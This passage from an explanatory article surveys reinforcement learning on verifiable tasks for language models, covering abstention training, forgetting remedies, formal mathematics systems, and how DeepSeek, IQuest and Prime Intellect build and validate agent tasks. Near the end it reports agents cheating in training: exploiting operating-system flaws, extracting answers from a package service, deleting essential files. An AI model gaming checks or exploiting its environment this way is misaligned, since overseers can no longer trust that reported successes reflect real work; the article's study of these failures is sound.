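Training can also widen the range of problems a model solves while reducing the variety in how it approaches them. In the puzzle experiment by Maniparambil and colleagues, pass@32 rose even though the model largely stopped trying alternatives.

### Questions that have no answer

The usual reward scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. A guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average, so guessing is always at least as good as declining.

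Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested the effect by having o3-mini make competition problems unanswerable. In one original problem, someone writes the whole numbers from 1 up to some limit on a blackboard and erases one of them. The rest average 35 7/17, so the missing number is 7. If the problem doesn't say that the list starts at 1, several answers are possible. A model trained in the ordinary way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

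Song and colleagues trained four models on ordinary problems, then trained other copies after replacing 10% of the data with unanswerable versions. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer, and on the unanswerable versions, only declining to answer earned a reward. The table shows how often the models declined to answer new unanswerable problems, and their accuracy on 40 ordinary problems from the AMC competition.

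| Model | Declined, ordinary training | Declined, with 10% unanswerable | AMC accuracy, ordinary training | AMC accuracy, with 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 1% | 73% | 55% | 47% |
| The same, instruction-tuned | 2% | 90% | 57% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion | 0% | 1% | 57% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0% | 75% | 15% | 12% |

Three of the models learned to decline unanswerable questions, but the smallest did not and still lost 10 points on AMC. Song and colleagues call the loss in accuracy minimal, which is fair for MATH-500, where the Qwen models lost nothing, but not for AMC. Faulty training data may be partly responsible. A manual check found that about 13% of o3-mini's alterations had not produced a proper unanswerable question, and those problems may have taught the models to decline questions they could answer.

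The habit of declining to answer also spread to unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens live. The instruction-tuned Qwen model declined 99% of them, up from 9% with ordinary training. However, the test included no answerable questions, so a model that declined every factual question would have scored even higher. *Abstain-R1* (2026) proposes a more demanding reward that also requires the model to explain what is missing from the question.

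Xi and colleagues report related behaviour in trained agents, whose failures they had GPT-5-mini classify. In every environment, more than 10% of failures involved sticking to a belief without checking it. In the search environment, more than a fifth involved guessing or making something up. These figures cover only trained agents, so they can't show whether training made the problem worse.

### Remedies for forgetting

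The usual KL penalty applies only to the training problems, so it does little to protect abilities that those problems don't use. One alternative is to mix general data into the training. Phan and colleagues compared several ways of doing this with training on reasoning problems alone:

| Training data for the 7-billion-parameter vision model | Outlining objects | Text recognition | MathVerse (visual mathematics) |
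|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 65.1 | 39.5 | 26.3 |
| Reasoning problems only | 57.6 | 38.6 | 40.7 |
| General data in equal shares | 65.2 | 38.1 | 36.1 |
| The same, with a KL penalty | 65.1 | 39.6 | 34.0 |
| Replay of a limited set of general data | 64.8 | 35.5 | 37.6 |
| RECAP, equal shares with changing weights | 67.2 | 39.7 | 40.8 |

Ordinary mixing prevented the loss in outlining objects but gave up part of the gain in mathematics. Replay, which here meant adding a subset of general data half the size of the reasoning data, had the same drawback and led to the worst text recognition. Only RECAP, the method that Phan and colleagues propose, avoided a trade-off. It gives each training objective k a score s_k, which is higher if the objective's loss has recently been falling or fluctuating. With K objectives, the weight of each is

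λ_k = K × exp(s_k / 5) / (sum of exp(s_j / 5) over all objectives j)

The changes in weight are small. After the first 100 steps, the reasoning reward has a score of about 1.3 and the format reward about 1.0, so the reasoning reward gets only 1.06 (e^0.06) times the weight of the format reward. Such a small adjustment late in training is unlikely to account for a gain of nearly five points on MathVerse. Larger differences early in training, or chance, may have contributed.

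General data protects only the abilities that it covers, and a developer may not know in advance which ones are at risk. Kumar and colleagues therefore use sequences of random tokens. Before training, they record what the original model predicts after each token in 1,280 such sequences. During training, they penalise the model if its predictions on the same sequences change. For each position, the penalty is proportional to

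‖average embedding of the predicted next token now − the same average before training‖²

An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model. Tokens with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings, so moving probability from "big" to "large" counts as a smaller change than moving it from "big" to "seven". The random text doesn't have to contain useful knowledge, because it is used to check whether the model's behaviour has changed.

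The experiments covered three visual tasks and three model sizes. The table gives the largest drop on any other test across the nine combinations, leaving out one in which the model trained with elastic weight consolidation did not learn the task well enough.

| Method | Largest drop |
|---|---|
| GSPO without protection | 53.2% |
| GSPO with elastic weight consolidation, which restricts changes to important parameters | 94.1% |
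| GRPO with a KL penalty on the training problems | 36.0% |
| GSPO with recorded predictions on real data | 20.2% |
| GSPO with recorded predictions on random tokens | 9.1% |

Random tokens also reduced the largest drop across the text-only runs from 7.2% to 2.7%, with almost no change in what the models learned. The method added about 11% to the time for each training step. It also works for imitation, and in one vision model it cut the largest drop from 78.8% to 9.1%, while accuracy on the new task fell only from 95.1% to 92.5%. This suggests much of the forgetting caused by imitation is avoidable. The method can't protect an ability that directly conflicts with the new task, as in the arithmetic with redefined symbols.

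Another option is to train on several domains, and the order can matter less than expected. Xi and colleagues trained an agent in the online shop and then in the crafting game. Its shopping score barely changed, from 86.5 to 86.3, and its crafting score reached 82.5, compared with 80.9 for an agent trained only on crafting. Training in all five environments one after another worked about as well as training on a mixture, although the agent lost more of its ability in the search and household tasks. Order mattered more in environments where the agents had not trained. Agents that trained in BabyAI before the search engine scored 15.6 points higher in the crafting game than those that trained in the reverse order.

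Training on a second domain doesn't always undo the harm from training on the first. An agent trained only on crafting scored 38.3 in the shop, but further training in BabyAI lowered that score to 23.0. Developers can also train on domains separately at first, as DeepSeek did by training separate specialists for DeepSeek-V4.

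## What model developers report

Most of the experiments so far used models with at most 32 billion parameters. Developers' reports show that training on verified problems also works in models with hundreds of billions of parameters. These reports are much weaker evidence about which change caused the improvement. A new release usually changes the architecture, the initial training, the problems and the amount of reinforcement learning at once, and developers rarely repeat such an expensive run with one of these changes left out. They also choose which results to publish.

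The leading US laboratories publish little about the problems they train on. According to The Decoder's *Prime Intellect launches an open platform for reinforcement learning environments*, the San Francisco start-up Prime Intellect created its platform to counter the closed systems of the major laboratories. The company has a commercial interest in describing those systems as closed, but the description is consistent with the public record. The most detailed accounts come from Google DeepMind's work on formal mathematics, Chinese developers and open projects.

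### Formal mathematics

*Solving Olympiad Geometry without Human Demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, which learned from generated theorems. A program drew random geometric diagrams, used a set of rules to derive every consequence it could, and traced each one back to the premises and steps it needed. This produced about 100 million theorems with proofs. In some 9 million of them, the proof used a point that the theorem didn't mention, such as the midpoint of a side. These examples taught a language model to suggest extra points, which the rule-based program could not do by itself. Together, the model and the program solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems, compared with 10 for the best earlier program. Imitating program-written proofs worked well here, but the test was in the same narrow subject as the training.

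Problems in other branches of mathematics are harder to generate from random diagrams. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a system that learns by reinforcement learning to write proofs in Lean. To create its training problems, a language model translated about 1 million problems in ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. The translations were often wrong, and the first attempt succeeded 60% of the time. A mistranslation does far less harm here than a wrong answer key, because Lean checks a proof of whatever statement the system received. A mistranslated problem is just a different problem, and AlphaProof can disprove a false statement instead of proving it.

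When a target problem was too hard, AlphaProof generated many variants of it, trained on those, and returned to the original. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad it solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved a fourth. Google DeepMind (2024) reported a joint score of 28 out of 42 points, one below the gold-medal threshold of 29, which 58 of the 609 human contestants reached. The systems worked under different conditions from the contestants, since people translated the problems into Lean by hand and the systems took up to three days on some of them. By late 2026, AI was solving open problems in research mathematics.

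### How DeepSeek built tasks for agents

DeepSeek has published more than most companies about its training problems. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), its report on a model with 671 billion parameters, puts the computation for the later stages of training at more than 10% of the cost of the initial training. The model practised on about 85,000 tasks for agents:

| Type of task | Number | Tools and data | Where the questions came from |
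|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | Real | Models wrote them |
| Repairing software | 24,667 | Real | Existing material |
| Solving problems with a code interpreter | 5,908 | Real | Existing material |
| General tasks, such as planning a trip | 4,417 | Generated | Models wrote them |

Only the general tasks, about 5% of the total, are synthetic throughout.

Each type of problem needs its own check. For software repair, DeepSeek collected millions of bug reports from GitHub and the changes that fixed them. An agent set up each project so its tests would run, and DeepSeek kept the task only if the known fix made at least one failing test pass and broke no passing tests.

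For web search, one agent explored an obscure subject and wrote a question with an answer. Several other agents attempted the question, and a further agent checked all the answers by searching. The question was kept only if the checking agent judged the first agent's answer right and every other answer wrong. This rule selects hard questions, but it would also select questions where the first agent's answer was wrong and the checking agent missed the error, because competent agents would disagree with that answer. The quality of the collection therefore depends heavily on the checking agent.

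The general tasks take more work to build. An agent first fills a database, for instance with hotels, restaurants and attractions, and writes tools for searching it. It then proposes a simple task and writes two Python functions, one that solves the task and one that checks a solution. The solving function can reach the data only through the tools, so a model with the same tools could find the solution too. If the checking function rejects the solution, the agent revises either function until the solution passes. It then makes the task harder and repeats the process, adding tools if needed. Finally, DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning on the tasks and kept those that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts. This left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments.

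DeepSeek prints one of these problems, which asks for a plan for a three-day trip from Hangzhou with no repeated cities, hotels, restaurants or attractions. If the hotel on the second day costs at least 800 yuan, the two meals must cost less than 350 yuan together, both restaurants must be rated at least 4.0, and the afternoon attraction's ticket must cost less than 120 yuan. These limits are looser if the hotel costs between 500 and 800 yuan. Checking a plan takes a few lookups, but finding one that meets the conditions is harder. If each city had 20 hotels, 30 restaurants and 20 attractions, there would be 20 × 30 × 29 × 20 = 348,000 plans for one day and about 4 × 10¹⁶ for three days, even with the cities already chosen.

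The weak point is that one agent writes both functions, so it can make the same mistake in each. If it overlooked the rule against repeating a restaurant in both, the functions would still be consistent, and the checker would accept itineraries that break the rule. The 100 attempts would not reveal this, because they only filter out tasks whose checker accepts nothing.

### Training on synthetic tasks alone

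DeepSeek also ran a kind of experiment that developers rarely report. It took a version of V3.2 that had been fine-tuned but not trained by reinforcement learning, and applied reinforcement learning on the general synthetic tasks only, with long reasoning switched off. It compared the result with the starting model and with V3.2-Exp, an earlier release whose reinforcement learning for agents had covered only search and code.

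DeepSeek reports that training on the synthetic tasks substantially improved results on three tests: τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, and MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, in which agents operate various software services. It plots the gains as curves but does not give the numbers. Training in search and code environments did not improve results on these tests.

The first comparison is stronger because the same model improved after training on only synthetic tasks, and DeepSeek says its reinforcement learning did not include the test environments and tools. Some of the improvement may still come from learning to call tools in the right format, since there was no control with a reward for format alone. The second comparison is weaker because V3.2-Exp was a separate model with a different training history. It still suggests that training on many real search and coding tasks does not replace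 training on the kind of task an agent will later face. This agrees with the scaling study's finding that new environments help more than new tasks in old ones.

To see whether the tasks were hard enough to be useful, DeepSeek had four models attempt a random sample of 50:

| Model | Solved in one attempt | In two | In four |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 12% | 18% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34% | 47% | 62% |
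| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 51% | 65% | 74% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 62% | 75% | 82% |

If V3.2-Exp had a 12% chance of solving each task, it would solve 40% of them at least once in four attempts. It solved only 26%, so its successes were concentrated on the easier tasks, and many of the others would have given it little or no training signal.

### Merging specialists into one model

For V3.2, DeepSeek first used reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models in six areas: mathematics, programming, logic, general agent tasks, coding agents and search agents. These models then generated training data for the final model, which came close to their performance. A final stage of reinforcement learning on all subjects closed the remaining gap. DeepSeek combined the subjects in one stage to avoid the forgetting that can occur when a model is trained in successive stages.

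*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces the mixed stage with on-policy distillation. More than ten specialists, each fine-tuned and then trained with GRPO on problems from its own subject, serve as teachers for a single student. Training reduces

L = sum over teachers i of w_i × KL(student ‖ teacher i)

Here w_i is the weight of teacher i, and KL is the reverse KL divergence, as in single-teacher distillation. The aim is for the student to follow the mathematics teacher on mathematics and the programming teacher on code.

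DeepSeek computes this divergence over the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens instead of scoring only the token that the student wrote. Suppose that in the primes problem, the student assigns a probability of 0.40 to starting its list with 1, 0.50 to starting with 2, and 0.10 to starting with something else, while the teacher assigns 0.02, 0.95 and 0.03. The score for a single token would be −3.0, +0.64 or −1.2, depending on which token the student wrote. The average of these scores, weighted by the student's probabilities, is −1.0. Using the whole vocabulary gives this average directly, without the randomness, and DeepSeek reports that this makes training more stable.

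The verified problems are used before this last stage, to help produce the teachers. DeepSeek argues that merging this way avoids the performance loss that often follows mixed reinforcement learning or averaging models' parameters, but it presents this as practical experience rather than the result of a controlled comparison.

DeepSeek also trained the specialists on tasks that are hard to verify. It wrote lists of criteria and had the model in training grade attempts against them, while also training it to grade better. This extends reinforcement learning to many more subjects, but it brings back the danger that a model will learn to produce answers that fit the biases in its own grading.

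### Tasks drawn from real work

In September 2026, DeepSeek released a model with 552 billion parameters whose training relied on no new algorithm. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) instead credits better synthetic data and environments with "essentially all of the observed gains" from the later stages of training. Compared with the earlier V4-Flash, the scores rose far more on tasks for agents than on questions that need only reasoning:

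| Test | V4-Flash | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 89.9 | 90.9 |
| DeepSWE v1.1, software engineering | 54.4 | 74.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0, work in a command line | 7.6 | 30.0 |
| AutomationBench, office workflows | 37.7 | 54.8 |

Better agent tasks would produce this pattern, but the table doesn't show that they caused it. The new model also has almost twice as many parameters, a different architecture and different initial training. Even before reinforcement learning, it scored 79.4 on the HumanEval programming test, up from 69.5. The scores during reinforcement learning are somewhat better evidence, because they kept rising as the same model practised on the synthetic tasks. However, that rise could be due to the amount of practice rather than the quality of the tasks.

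DeepSeek treats each task as a problem, an environment and a checker for the result. A good task must be difficult, and none of its three parts can have serious flaws. DeepSeek trains a model to construct tasks by rewarding it for both qualities, much like the setter in self-play. It keeps monitoring tasks after accepting them, using the attempts from each new training run as further evidence of their quality, because a flaw in a checker may go unnoticed until a more capable model attempts the task.

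DeepSeek increasingly draws its training material from people's work. Employees and outside partners use its latest model in their routine jobs and can choose to share their interactions with it. DeepSeek uses these to build imitations of business software with the same input formats, outputs and restrictions as the real systems. It also recreates cases in which the model failed, so that the next model can be trained on them.

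Coding tasks come from difficult work sessions and popular GitHub projects, and pass through several agents. One decides whether the project can run in isolation and whether a program could check the result, then designs the task. A second installs the software, writes the tests and removes anything that would give away the solution. Several others attempt the task, and an inspector reviews their attempts for errors, mismatched tests and opportunities to cheat. If it finds a problem, a repair agent fixes the task and sends it back for another check.

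*IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes a 320-billion-parameter model that IQuest Research released the following month, and it shows how similar developers' methods have become. IQuest also builds tasks from software projects, documents and usage logs, trains specialists by reinforcement learning, and merges them by on-policy distillation. It uses four teachers, whereas V4.1-Flash has more than 40. IQuest draws on an official classification of occupations to cover a wide range of general work. For coding tasks, the reference solution must pass the tests and an attempt that does nothing must fail them. Like DeepSeek, IQuest reports no experiment that isolates the effect of these tasks.

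One of IQuest's examples shows how narrow training data can harm an agent. During a single long task, the model made 35 errors by using the wrong names or parameters for unfamiliar tools. An agent based on the model examined 6,054 tool calls and found that the training data heavily favoured one format for describing tools. IQuest then added other formats and retrained the model, but gives no before-and-after scores.

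Both developers also had to deal with cheating. Some of DeepSeek's agents exploited newly disclosed flaws in the operating system and extracted answers from a service that supplied software packages. Others deleted essential files and crashed their own environments, which DeepSeek counts as a failed attempt. IQuest removes solutions from project histories, blocks attempts to download them and searches completed attempts for signs of cheating. If the environment broke through no fault of the model, IQuest ensures that the attempt has no effect on training, and if the checker was faulty, it discards the attempt. This avoids the problem seen with the generated websites, where models were penalised for sensible actions on impossible tasks.

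### What the open collections contain

Open collections let outsiders look at the tasks themselves, and their names and totals can mislead. In February 2025, Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-1* (2025) announced 1.4 million tasks with checkers. "Synthetic" mainly refers to the reasoning traces, which DeepSeek-R1 wrote. People had written most of the problems:

| Type of task | Number | How the checker works |
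|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, mostly at high-school level | 777,000 | Compares the final answer |
| Science and technology questions from online forums | 313,000 | A language model compares the answer with the most popular reply |
| Programming problems | 144,000 | Runs tests |
| Changes to real software | 70,000 | A language model compares the result with the real change |
| Predicting the output of generated programs | 61,000 | Compares the output |

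Only the last group, about 4% of the total, is newly generated. Language models wrote functions that transform a piece of text, made them more complicated step by step, and ran them to obtain the answers. OpenAI's o1 solved almost none of the longest problems. The 144,000 programming problems include only about 36,000 distinct ones, which Prime Intellect translated into three more programming languages. For 28% of the whole collection, verification relies on a language model's judgement.

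By July 2026, Prime Intellect had turned its attention to agents. Its *Scaling Agentic RL* brings together 23 existing collections, with about 198,000 tasks in software engineering, 137,600 in web search and 28,600 in the command line. The total of roughly 365,000 includes well-known tests such as SWE-bench Verified and BrowseComp. A developer who trains on these tests can't then rely on them for evaluation.

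Prime Intellect checked several of the software collections by running the tests with the known fix and again with no changes. The tests should pass with the fix and fail without it. It repeated the runs to find tasks that passed only some of the time.

| Collection | Before validation | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 99% |
| SWE-Lego | 4,432 | 4,323 | 98% |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 85% |
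| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 | 47% |
| SWE-rebench-V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 | 20% |

Only 52% of the tasks in the five collections remained after validation. Some of the removed tasks could be solved without changing the code, while others had broken software or tests that depended on a network connection. Prime Intellect dropped whole programming languages from SWE-rebench-V2 because their environments didn't work. The total of 365,000 still includes all 32,079 of that collection's original tasks, and some other collections have not yet been validated, so the number of usable tasks is probably lower than the total.

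Even the validated tasks can reject correct work. Many tests come from the same code change as the known fix and may require a particular error message or internal function name, so an equally good fix that uses a different one would fail. Running the tests on the known fix can't reveal this problem, because that fix always passes them. Tasks can also reward bad work. Prime Intellect has seen agents in its own training runs get rewards by cheating. It now hides the tests until an attempt is over, but it still grades the work in the environment the agent used, so some risk of cheating remains.

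### Why developers are moving away from puzzles

The newer reports are mostly about training on software, search and office work, though models still train on puzzles and competition problems. DeepSeek explained this focus in 2025 by saying that open models lagged behind commercial ones at following instructions and handling unfamiliar situations as agents. By 2026 it also wanted to target failures that users had encountered. According to The Decoder, Prime Intellect argues that reinforcement learning makes sense only when a model faces changing situations, and is otherwise "just math". That goes too far, because models have gained a lot from mathematics and logic problems, but puzzles can't teach an agent what to do when a tool returns an error.

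Another reason is that generated workplaces tend to be too tidy. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents* (2026), from Tencent and Fudan University, describes WorkForge, a method that starts from experts' descriptions of their work and collects suitable files from the web. Its developers built matching workspaces from real files and from files written by a language model. The workspaces built from real files had 5.4 times as many files and 2.4 times as many file types, and relevant information was scattered among them instead of concentrated in a few obvious places. This comparison measures how realistic the workspaces look, not how much a model learns from them. A survey by Li, Jin and colleagues, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), reports that researchers have good methods for testing whether environments are correct but have studied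 their variety, complexity and realism much less.

WorkForge's training results are encouraging, though they come from imitation learning rather than reinforcement learning. On GDPval, a test of professional work, a 35-billion-parameter base model improved from 45.5 to 73.6. A 27-billion-parameter model that was already post-trained improved only from 79.4 to 82.4. Much of the base model's gain therefore probably came from learning how to work as an agent at all.

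Realistic tasks are also harder to check. A program can confirm the totals in a spreadsheet, but not whether a report explains them well, so WorkForge combines program checks with a language model's judgement. To test this combination, its developers selected three sets of 1,000 attempts from the same tasks and trained a model on each. Selecting attempts by program checks alone led to a score of 10.9 on APEX, another test of professional work. Selecting them by the language model's judgement alone led to 11.2, and selecting them by the average of both scores led to 15.4.
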